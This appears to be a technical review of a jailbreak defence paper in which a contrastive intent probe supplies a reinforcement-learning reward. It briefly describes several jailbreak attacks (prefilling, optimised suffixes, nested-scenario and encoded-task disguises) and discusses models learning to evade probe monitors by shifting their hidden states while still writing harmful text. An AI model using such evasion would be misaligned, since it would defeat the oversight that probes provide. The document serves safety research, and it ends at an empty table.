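Zhou and colleagues turn every request into several texts, which they call views. A harmful request gives four kinds:

- the request alone
- the request followed by a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is"
- the request followed by an optimised suffix
- the request followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, for many values of $k$

Each harmless request appears in two forms, alone and followed by the first $k$ tokens of a helpful answer. The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

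The paper isn't consistent about this list. An appendix includes a harmless request followed by "Sure", but the main description of the data doesn't. Zhou and colleagues also count "I cannot" as a style the probe should ignore, yet none of the views contains a refusal. The missing refusals matter more, because TSC-GRPO later applies the probe to answers that turn into refusals, and the probe's training doesn't determine its output there.

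### The two losses

The alignment loss pulls together the outputs for two different views, $x_i$ and $x_j$, of the same request $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_i,x_j}\left[\|g(h_i)-g(h_j)\|^2\right]$$

where $g$ is the probe and $h_i$ is the hidden state for view $x_i$. The uniformity loss pushes different requests apart. For each of the $B$ requests in a batch, it takes the distance to the nearest other output:

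$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\Big(\min_{j\neq i}\|g(h_i)-g(h_j)\|\Big)$$

The probe minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

For example, suppose the probe's outputs lie in a plane and a batch contains one request about burglary and one about baking bread:

| View | Probe output |
|---|---|
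| Burglary request alone | (1, 0) |
| Burglary request, then "Sure, here is" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Bread request alone | (0, 1) |
| Bread request, then the start of a recipe | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The squared distance between the two burglary outputs is $0.2^2+0.6^2=0.4$. The two bread outputs are equally far apart, so the alignment loss is 0.4. The uniformity loss uses the two views without an answer, which are $\sqrt2$ apart and are each other's nearest neighbours, so it is $-\ln\sqrt2\approx-0.347$. With $\lambda=0.8$, the value that gave Zhou and colleagues the strongest defence against GCG, the total is $0.4-0.8\times0.347\approx0.123$.

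The best possible probe for this batch would send both burglary views to (1, 0) and both bread views to (−1, 0). The alignment loss would then be 0, the uniformity loss $-\ln2\approx-0.693$, and the total about −0.555. The uniformity term is there to rule out a useless probe that gives the same output for everything. Such a probe would also have an alignment loss of 0, but its uniformity loss would be infinite.

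The formula doesn't specify which view of each request enters the uniformity loss. If all four outputs were included, the nearest neighbour of each would be the other view of the same request. The uniformity loss would then push apart the same pairs that the alignment loss pulls together, and would become infinite if the two outputs in a pair were identical. So the uniformity loss presumably uses one view per request.

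Neither loss contains a label for harm. If the batch also includes a second burglary request, worded differently, the uniformity loss is lowest when the three requests form an equilateral triangle with sides of length $\sqrt3$. The two burglary requests are then as far from each other as either is from the bread request. An ideal output therefore identifies which request the user made, but not whether it was harmful.

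In practice, a small network may give similar outputs for similar hidden states, so harmful requests could still end up near one another. But no part of the training encourages this, and the uniformity loss works against it. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless expect the two losses together to preserve the distinction between harmful and safe intents. The losses do this in a weak sense, since a vector that identifies the request also determines whether it is harmful. Detecting harm from the vector would take a further classifier, which would have to learn separately which requests are harmful. Identifying the request may be enough for TSC-GRPO, because its reward compares each hidden state's vector with the vector for the original request.

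### The theorem

Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about identifiability, which is whether one can in principle recover hidden variables from the data they generated. Under two assumptions, a probe that minimises the combined loss recovers $c$ up to an invertible transformation. Each intent gives exactly one output and no two intents share one, though the output need not equal $c$.

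One assumption is independence, meaning that knowing the style provides no information about the intent. The other is connectivity. If you draw a point for every style in which a request can appear, and a line between any two styles that the training treats as a matching pair, you must be able to get from any point to any other along the lines. Zhou and colleagues satisfy this by building every view from the bare request, which links all the others.

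The proof first uses the alignment loss. If this loss is zero, matching views have equal outputs, and because chains of matching views connect all views of a request, they all have the same output. The output therefore depends only on the intent. It could still be the same for every intent, so the second step uses the uniformity loss, which favours outputs with high entropy, meaning that they are spread out as widely as possible. Giving two intents the same output would lower the entropy, so every intent has its own output when the loss is at its minimum.

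Both parts of this argument have precedents in research on images. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. They defined alignment and uniformity as separate, measurable properties. They also proved that, as the number of comparison images grows without limit, the contrastive loss splits into one term that perfect alignment minimises and another that perfect uniformity minimises.

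The closest precedent for the theorem is by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They proved that a network recovers content, up to an invertible transformation, if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\right]-H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two versions of an image with the same content, and $H$ is the entropy of the output. Zhou and colleagues' loss has the same form, with the nearest-neighbour term as an estimate of entropy.

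### Where the assumptions fail

Zhou and colleagues argue that harm and style are independent in their data by construction. Their two-by-two table shows harmful and harmless requests, each alone and followed by "Sure". The argument works for those two styles, provided the harmless "Sure" view is really in the data, but not for the others. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and one view of each kind listed in the main description, harmful requests account for four of every six views. Independence would require the same two-thirds share within each style, but the share is one half among bare requests and 100% among requests with an optimised suffix, so an optimised suffix still predicts harm perfectly.

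This is less damaging than it looks, because the theorem doesn't need content and style to be independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let content influence style, provided that every combination of the two can occur. Zhou and colleagues assume independence to guarantee the same condition, but their data don't meet it, since no harmless request comes with an optimised suffix. The probe therefore learns to disregard suffixes on harmful requests, but the training data don't determine its output for a harmless request followed by gibberish, which it might well classify as harmful.

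More data could fill that gap, but not the one left by partial answers. The first fifty tokens of a set of burglary instructions count as style in this framework, but they describe burglary and wouldn't occur in an answer about bread. They therefore carry the content that the probe is supposed to find elsewhere. For these views, a probe could get close to the right output without using the request.

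Zhou and colleagues leave out a further assumption made by von Kügelgen and colleagues, who require $f$ to be invertible so that an observation always retains its content. The theorem is false without some such condition, and the condition rules out semantic representation decay in the literal sense.

The second step of the proof also has a gap. Merging two intents lowers the entropy of a discrete variable, but the uniformity loss estimates differential entropy, the version for continuous quantities, which can rise or fall when outputs are only stretched or squeezed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that the outputs at the minimum are uniformly distributed, then using a separate result to show that the mapping is one-to-one. Zhou and colleagues could probably repair their proof the same way, given the same technical conditions.

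### What a real probe can inherit from the theorem

Even a corrected theorem would describe an ideal that training can't reach. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that their own result assumes unlimited data and a loss at its global minimum, while real training uses a finite sample and may end at a higher loss. Wang and Isola point out that with altered copies of a finite set of examples, no network can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, because perfect alignment maps all copies of an example to one point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly. At best, the probe can give each training request a distinct and stable output, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this for requests outside the training set.

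The size of the output matters too. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their network more output dimensions than the content needed, it used the spare ones to encode style, because that raised the entropy. They knew the number of content dimensions in their simulations because they had generated the data, but nobody knows how many dimensions intent has.

They also measured what happens when style depends on content. When the two were independent, a regression on the network's output explained essentially all of the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style. When content influenced style, it explained 99% of the variation in content and 80% of the variation in style. Content then predicted much of the style, so even an output containing only content carried a lot of information about style. The probe's training data have the same kind of dependence, because the text of a partial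 answer depends on the request. So finding traces of the answer in the probe's output wouldn't show that its training had failed.

A more basic limit is that the training objective does not separate a request's intent from its wording. The framework defines content as whatever stays the same across the views, so the choice of views determines what counts as content. Every view in TSC-GRPO contains the original request word for word, and only the text after it changes, so the exact wording counts as content just as the intent does. A probe that only recognised the words would therefore drive both losses as low as one that detected the intent. If the training data contained two paraphrases of one harmful request, the uniformity loss would push their representations apart.

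The connectivity assumption doesn't help here because it concerns only the styles in the data, which don't include role play, translation or disguise as a programming task. A probe could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still give an unrelated output when somebody puts the request inside a story.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw something similar with rendered images of seven kinds of object. None of their alterations changed the kind of object, so it should always have counted as content. Yet when they only distorted colours, a linear classifier identified the object from the network's output just 42% of the time. With only small crops, its accuracy was 14%, which is chance, and with both alterations it was 100%. They suggest that with a single alteration the network used shortcuts, encoding other features that the alteration hadn't disturbed. For the causal intent probe, the words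 of the request are an obvious shortcut of this kind.

### What makes the probe "causal"

The word "causal" has several meanings in this literature. Zhou and colleagues take theirs from causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden variables that produced the data. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' version, content can influence style but not the reverse, and an altered image shows how the original would have looked with the same content but a different style. Zhou and colleagues treat two views of one request like the original and altered images. They change the text that follows the request and train the probe to give the same output regardless.

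In interpretability research, "causal probing" usually means intervening on a model's hidden states. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from the hidden states and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If nothing changes, the model wasn't relying on that property, however accurately a probe could detect it. Zhao and colleagues used steering, a related test, to show that their harmfulness direction affects a model's judgement of a request.

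These tests depend on an intervention that removes the target property without damaging other information. If part of the property remains, the model can still use it, and if other information is damaged, the model's behaviour changes for unrelated reasons. Later work on the reliability of causal probing therefore examines both how completely an intervention changes its target and how much it affects everything else.

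The causal intent probe is not a causal probe in this sense, because Zhou and colleagues never use it to edit a hidden state and see whether the model starts or stops refusing. Nor does it involve a causal graph of a prompt's features, which is what "causal" refers to in some other jailbreak research.

### Harm probes and surface words

Zhou and colleagues don't test whether their probe relies on the words of the request. Research on ordinary harm probes suggests it could. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful datasets from harmless ones, using final-layer hidden states from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases exceeded 95% on most pairs of datasets. A high score on such data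 is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, where the correct label for both rewritten versions is "harmless":

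| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified roughly three-quarters of the cleaned prompts as harmful, but mostly stopped doing so once the phrasing changed. They seem to have learned how AdvBench prompts are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

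The cleaning may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A model might reasonably treat some of these prompts as misspelt versions of harmful ones.

Their results on new datasets also need careful interpretation. A probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts, recognised only 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as harmful with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the low accuracy could come from all the scores shifting past a fixed threshold, as it could in the decay experiment.

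Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by measuring how well each detector ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. They tested 15 models on prompts rewritten with different wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. At the last token of the request, Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness scores, ranked prompts less accurately on every model than a classifier that used only word and word-pair frequencies. Better probes at the same position did about as well as classifiers trained on the same examples using sentence embeddings (general-purpose vectors that summarise a text), so access to the model's internal states at that position gave no clear advantage over reading the text.

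Probes at the last template token, just before the answer, did better. When Mishra and colleagues set them to raise as many false alarms as the model had needless refusals, they caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. But this advantage seems to come from reading the model's decision to refuse. To check, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's probe than a prompt A answered. Their statistic is

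$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

If both probes gave the same scores, based only on the prompt, any success at predicting A's refusals would be matched by an equal failure at predicting B's, and $\Pi_{AB}$ would be 0. Using each model's chance of refusing as the score gave a $\Pi_{AB}$ of 0.45 to 0.49. On this and related tests, probe scores at the end of the request were largely independent of the model's decision, while scores just before the answer followed it. This supports Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. It also means that anyone building a harm probe faces a trade-off, because the position where the probe best reflects the request is also where it adds little information beyond the text.

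An exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace illustrates this, although it is a weak source and carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong. They computed harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing, the directions ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 90% of the time. Such a network can't understand harm, so the directions must have relied on the words. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early figure fell to between 60% and 80%. By the end of training, it was high even on the reworded prompts.

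So hidden states can contain information beyond vocabulary, even if a probe doesn't always find it. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking the models whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, including those where the probes had failed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a clearer success for probes on a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the property the cues were meant to obscure 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for stronger classifiers given only the text.

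*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the most optimistic account of harm probes, concluding that hidden states contain safety information that simple classifiers can use. Its probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark. But the paper leaves robustness to attack for future work, and the word-counting results show that a high score on a familiar dataset can mean little.

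The causal intent probe could be trained with paraphrases of each request as additional views, so that the exact wording would no longer stay constant. The batches could also include pairs of requests that differ only in the word that makes one of them harmful. Such pairs would often be nearest neighbours, so the uniformity loss would push them apart, and the probe could no longer rely on a prompt's general appearance. The paraphrases would have to cover the disguises attackers use, because the alignment loss only trains the probe to ignore variations present in its training data.

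## Using the probe as a reward in reinforcement learning

The first stage of TSC-GRPO leaves the language model unchanged. In the second, Zhou and colleagues freeze the causal intent probe and train the model. They have the model generate several continuations from a compromised context and use the probe to penalise those that stay close to the original request. The model should learn to break off and refuse, no matter how its answer began.

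### How GRPO works

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A score means little by itself, because a reward of −20 is excellent if other answers to the same prompt get −50 and poor if they get 0. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, therefore trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid that cost. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

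$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, which is positive if the answer did better than the group average. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,j}\Big)\right]$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,j}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $j$, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the answer. It starts at 1. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the ratio, so training makes the answer's tokens more likely. If the advantage is negative, training makes them less likely. The clipping removes any incentive to push the ratio above $1+\epsilon$ in a good answer or below $1-\epsilon$ in a bad one,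 so that a single batch can't change the model too much.

The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$D_{i,j}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to the token. This estimates the KL divergence between the two models. For example, it is about 0.31 when the reference model gives a token 20% and the trained model gives it 10%. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

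The KL term matters more when the reward comes from a learned model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of GRPO, points out that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on, and that the KL term helps keep the answers of the model being trained close to such text. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't have this weakness, so researchers who train on such problems often drop the term. TSC-GRPO's reward comes from two learned networks, so there is good reason to keep the term.

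The protection the term gives depends on the reference model. Zhou and colleagues write that this is often the model that sampled the current batch. If they did this, the term restrains each update but not the total drift over many updates. Using the original model as the reference would restrain both. They don't report $\beta$ or the group size. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04 and 64 answers per question.

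### Starting from a compromised context

An aligned model almost never begins a harmful answer by itself, so Zhou and colleagues choose the starting point for it. For each harmful request, they take one of the altered views from the probe's training data (with a compliant opening, an optimised suffix or a partial answer), and the current model writes a group of continuations from it. For harmless requests, the model answers as usual.

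They call this a "fork-in-the-road" scenario because they expect some continuations to continue the harmful answer and others to turn into a late-stage refusal. All the continuations in a group share a starting point, so the advantage depends only on what the model did next. The forced text isn't part of the continuation, so training doesn't make the model more likely to write it.

This differs from the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, where the model imitates a refusal that somebody else supplied. In TSC-GRPO, the model has to produce the refusal itself before training can reinforce it. That should be feasible for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied only about half the time in Qi and colleagues' prefilling tests, so many groups should contain both outcomes. A model that almost never recovers from a bad start would have much less to learn from. (RECAP, another training method, applies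 a similar idea to prefilled reasoning.)

The starting points don't include the bare harmful request, so the model practises refusing from its first token only when an optimised suffix follows the request. The suffixes come from the first stage, so one that worked on the original model may stop working as training changes the model, and it would then provide little practice at resisting an attack.

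### Scoring the continuations

Let $z$ be the probe's output for the original request, and $g(h_t)$ its output for the hidden state at token $t$ of the continuation. Each token incurs a penalty if the two vectors are more similar than a threshold $\tau$:

$$p_t=\max\big(0,\;\cos(g(h_t),z)-\tau\big)$$

The causal reward is minus the sum of these penalties, and the total reward adds the score of a general reward model:

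$$R_{\text{causal}}=-\sum_t p_t,\qquad R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{general}}+\alpha R_{\text{causal}}$$

Zhou and colleagues got the strongest defence against GCG with $\tau=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$.

For example, suppose $\tau=0.2$, we leave out the general reward, and the model writes four continuations of the same harmful opening. Harmful tokens have a similarity of 0.7, so each gets a penalty of 0.5. Refusal tokens have a similarity of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so they get no penalty.

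| Continuation | Causal reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful tokens | −50 | −1.60 |
| 40 harmful tokens | −20 | −0.09 |
| 5 harmful tokens, then a 20-token refusal | −2.5 | 0.78 |
| Immediate stop | 0 | 0.91 |

The average reward is about −18.1 and the standard deviation about 20, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training would make the long harmful answer much less likely and the refusal more likely. But an empty continuation is best under this reward, because no answer can score above 0.

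GRPO's division by length further favours stopping immediately. To do so, the model writes only the token that marks the end of the answer. That token gets the whole advantage of 0.91, while each of the 25 tokens in the refusal gets about 0.03. Without some other reward, the model could quickly learn to stop whenever it is partway through a harmful answer. This would be safe, but not very helpful to a user who wants to know why the answer stopped.

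Zhou and colleagues include the general reward to prevent this kind of collapse. With $\alpha=0.9$, the five harmful tokens lower the refusal's reward by 2.25 points, so the refusal beats the empty answer only if the general reward model scores it more than 2.25 points higher. For the 100-token harmful answer to beat the refusal, its general score would have to be more than 42.75 points higher. The choice between long harmful answers and refusals therefore probably depends on the penalty, while the choice between answers with small penalties depends on the general reward. How easily the general reward can separate those answers depends on the scale of its scores, which they don't discuss.

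Their general reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of eight such models, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and reports strong results on safety as well as general quality. This model may already score refusals above harmful answers, so some of the safety training may come from the "general" part of the reward. That part probably doesn't account for all of the safety training, since setting $\alpha$ to 0 left the trained models considerably more vulnerable to GCG.

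Advantages are relative to the group, so a harmful answer can get a positive advantage if the others score worse. Suppose all four continuations are harmful, with 100, 80, 60 and 40 tokens. Their rewards are −50, −40, −30 and −20, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The 40-token harmful answer gets a larger advantage than the refusal did in the first example. Training on this group pushes the model to end harmful answers sooner, but not to refuse.

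The same arithmetic applies to four refusals that begin after slightly different numbers of harmful tokens. If they score −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1, their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts whose answers barely differ in reward. In TSC-GRPO, small errors in the probe could therefore have a large effect once the model refuses reliably.

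### One score for the whole answer

Zhou and colleagues add up the probe's per-token scores before GRPO uses them, though they describe the summed penalty as "fine-grained feedback" on each token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when GRPO rewards only the finished answer, every token in that answer gets the same advantage. So in the first example, the five harmful tokens before the refusal get the same advantage of 0.78 as the refusal, and training makes them more likely too.

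This should partly average out over many groups. Continuations that refuse sooner have higher rewards, so harmful tokens appear more often in answers with low advantages. The learning signal is noisier than token-level feedback would be, but it still favours earlier refusals.

Dividing by length also weakens the link between the number of harmful tokens and how strongly training discourages each one. The 100-token harmful answer has an advantage of −1.60, or only −0.016 per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this makes GRPO penalise long bad answers too weakly, and recommends removing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. In TSC-GRPO, the summed penalty works against this by giving longer harmful answers lower rewards, but the two effects together make it hard to predict how strongly training discourages any particular harmful token.

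*DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, a version of GRPO that scores each step of an answer, normalises the scores, and gives each token the sum of the scores from that point onwards. Applied to the raw penalties in the example, this would give the five harmful tokens −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and every refusal token 0. The refusal would no longer receive the same credit as the harmful text before it. TSC-GRPO already computes a penalty for each token, so the change would need no new measurements.

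It wouldn't necessarily improve the results, though. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested step-level rewards on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment according to how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this reward than with ordinary GRPO. But the extra continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated, and with equal token budgets the model was 14.3 points less accurate than with ordinary GRPO.

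A probe would avoid most of that extra computation because it scores the existing tokens without generating more. A more relevant experiment by Singh and colleagues used a different training recipe and gave both methods the same number of updates. Adding the step-level reward with a small weight made no meaningful difference. With a large weight, accuracy was 12.4 points lower, even though a separate test found that the reward still pointed in the right direction. They think the model may have over-optimised the reward. A token-level penalty in TSC-GRPO would need the same kind of test before anyone could assume it was better.

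### Intent doesn't change when the model refuses

The example assumed that similarity drops from 0.7 to 0.1 when the model starts to refuse. The second stage depends on such a drop, and Zhou and colleagues explain the reward by saying that a refusal breaks the similarity and brings the penalty down to zero. But the first stage trains the probe to ignore style, and they count "I cannot" as a style. A probe can't both ignore "I cannot" and respond to it with a drop in similarity.

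The conflict arises because a request's intent is fixed once the user has sent it, and every answer in a GRPO group responds to the same request. A perfect measure of intent would therefore give every answer the same score. If TSC-GRPO averaged the penalties over each answer, they would all get the same causal reward, and the probe would contribute nothing to training. TSC-GRPO adds the penalties up instead, so the rewards differ, but only with the answer's length.

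The next table shows the effect. In the last column, refusal tokens have the same similarity as harmful ones. (With a perfectly invariant probe, both would be at 1 rather than 0.7, which would make every penalty larger without changing the order.)

| Continuation | Reward if refusals score 0.1 | Reward if refusals score 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful tokens | −50 | −50 |
| 40 harmful tokens | −20 | −20 |
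| 5 harmful tokens, then a 20-token refusal | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 harmful tokens, then a 120-token refusal | −2.5 | −62.5 |
| Immediate stop | 0 | 0 |

With an invariant probe, a careful refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives scores worse than 100 tokens of harmful instructions. If this refusal replaced the short one in the original group of four, its advantage would be −1.19, while the 40-token harmful answer would have an advantage of 0.53. The general reward could correct some of this, but the penalty it would have to offset grows with the length of the refusal.

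The actual probe is presumably not invariant to everything, so its output for refusals has to be measured. The paper's introduction describes a probe that learns to tell harmful compliance from safe refusal, but without refusals among the training views, nothing guarantees that it learns this distinction.

Similarity may stay high after a refusal because the harmful request is still in the context, and the probe has learned to give the same output after many kinds of added text. Refusals also often name the topic they decline to discuss. But the similarity could fall if the probe has learned to rely on the harmful content of partial answers, which a refusal lacks. In that case the reward would work because the probe was tracking the answer's content rather than the user's intent.

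The threshold might not filter out refusals even if the probe's output for them were unrelated to the request. The cosine similarity between random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. About 16% of unrelated vectors would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.2 in 25 dimensions, compared with about 2% in 100 dimensions. Zhou and colleagues describe the probe's output only as low-dimensional. If the number of dimensions is small, long refusals would build up a penalty by chance.

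A fall in the attack success rate wouldn't show which of these things happened. A probe that penalised refusals as much as harmful text would still lower the rate by teaching the model to keep its answers short, since a model that stops after a few words gives few harmful answers. The paper doesn't include the direct check, which would be to force a harmful opening, append a written refusal, and plot the similarity token by token. It also doesn't compare the length of refusals before and after training, which would help.

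Using a separate probe for each job would remove the conflict fairly easily. One could detect the intent of the request and determine whether a penalty applies at all, and its output should not change if the model refuses. The other could be trained on labelled examples to detect whether the current text is supplying harmful content. Its output would set the size of the penalty, and should change if the model refuses.

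### Harmless requests

The formula for the total reward doesn't exclude harmless requests. A helpful answer about baking bread should stay close to the request, and the alignment loss trains the probe to keep the two together. If the penalty applied here, a 300-token answer with a similarity of 0.7 would incur a penalty of 150, or 135 after multiplying by $\alpha$, and the model would learn to give very short answers or to change the subject.

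So Zhou and colleagues probably apply the penalty only to harmful requests, which would fit their description of $z$ as a "malicious intent vector", though they don't state this explicitly. If so, the dataset a request comes from, HEx-PHI or Alpaca, determines whether the penalty applies, and the probe only measures how closely the answer sticks to a request already labelled as harmful.

The model then has to infer what the penalised requests have in common. Harmful intent is one possibility, but there are easier cues. Because the forced contexts all come with harmful requests, the model could learn to refuse any request with an optimised suffix. "Sure" is a less reliable cue, because answers to harmless requests often begin with it too. Harmless requests with the same suffixes and forced openings would make these cues useless, as would requests that only look harmful, of which Alpaca probably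 contains few.

### Whose hidden states the probe reads

During the second stage, the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original may both be in memory. Zhou and colleagues freeze the probe but don't say which model's hidden states it reads. The choice affects what the model being trained can learn from the reward.

If the frozen copy reads the continuation and the probe scores the copy's hidden states, the reward depends only on the text. The trained model then can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states unless it also writes something different, though it might still find wording that the probe misjudges.

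If the hidden states come from the model being trained, the model could also increase its reward by moving those states away from the vector for the original request while still writing harmful text. Training would then have changed the representation instead of the behaviour, but the higher reward would make it look successful. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models can learn to evade some types of probe through reinforcement learning, while other types are robust.

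Harmless drift in the hidden states could also weaken the penalties. The probe was trained on the original model's hidden states, and reinforcement learning gradually changes them for reasons unrelated to the reward. The request vector $z$ stays fixed, so the similarity could fall for all tokens, including harmful ones. The general reward would then increasingly determine what the model learns.

If the probe read the trained model's own hidden states, the reward would also conflict with intent pinning, which is meant to keep the signal of harmful intent constant. The penalty is lowest when the hidden states are least similar to the request's intent vector, so the reward favours a weaker signal, and nothing in the second stage rewards the model for preserving it. Using a frozen copy removes this conflict because the reward no longer depends directly on the trained model's hidden states, but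 pinning would then have to emerge as a side effect of learning to refuse.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct or withdraw its own factual errors. To discourage evasion, they ran the reward probes on the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model and added scores for whether each response was readable and on topic. The system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when it used a separate set of probes to detect errors and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided.

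Prasad and colleagues also tested whether training had made the probes unreliable. When they ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states instead of the original's, the rate of successful corrections was essentially the same. They conclude that their precaution worked in this case, because it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe. They add that more optimisation could change this.

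That result is encouraging for TSC-GRPO, but the two rewards differ in two important ways. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on labels for the behaviour they wanted, which was whether a response had resolved the error, while the causal intent probe has no labels for refusal or harmful compliance. They also multiplied the probe's score by the quality scores, so an unreadable response earned little however high its probe score. TSC-GRPO adds its two rewards, so a large penalty can outweigh the quality score.

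Another option is to retrain the probe during the second stage. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar with its reward model in an iterative version of GRPO, because a reward model trained on old answers may not be good enough to supervise a model that has since changed. The new probe would need labelled examples from the current model, including refusals, which would also help fill the gap in the original training data.

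Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model is simpler and may add almost no compute. If the reference model in the KL term is the original model, it already processes every sampled token to compute its probabilities, which also produces the hidden states the probe needs. Comparing the probe's scores on the frozen and trained models at the end of training would then show how far the trained model's representation had moved.

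## What the tests of TSC-GRPO found

Zhou and colleagues applied TSC-GRPO to four open models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 7B and 14B sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They mention six models but name only these four. They trained on requests from HEx-PHI and ran the main tests on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using eight kinds of attack.

### Eight attacks on four models

Prefilling and GCG suffixes closely resemble the compromised contexts in the training data. The other six attacks change the prompt in ways the training mostly didn't cover. AutoDAN and PAIR keep rewriting a prompt until it works. ReNeLLM and DeepInception hide the request in nested scenarios, and CodeChameleon encrypts it and presents it as a programming task. The in-context attack (ICA) adds examples of harmful answers to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also list many-shot jailbreaking, which uses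 far more examples, but report no results for it.

The strongest overall of the defences compared with TSC-GRPO was progressive self-reflection (PSR), which Phan, Li and Lei (2025) introduced in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. Each table cell gives three attack success rates (ASRs) in percent: with no added defence, with PSR and with TSC-GRPO. There are no PSR results for Llama-2.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
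|---|---|---|---|---|
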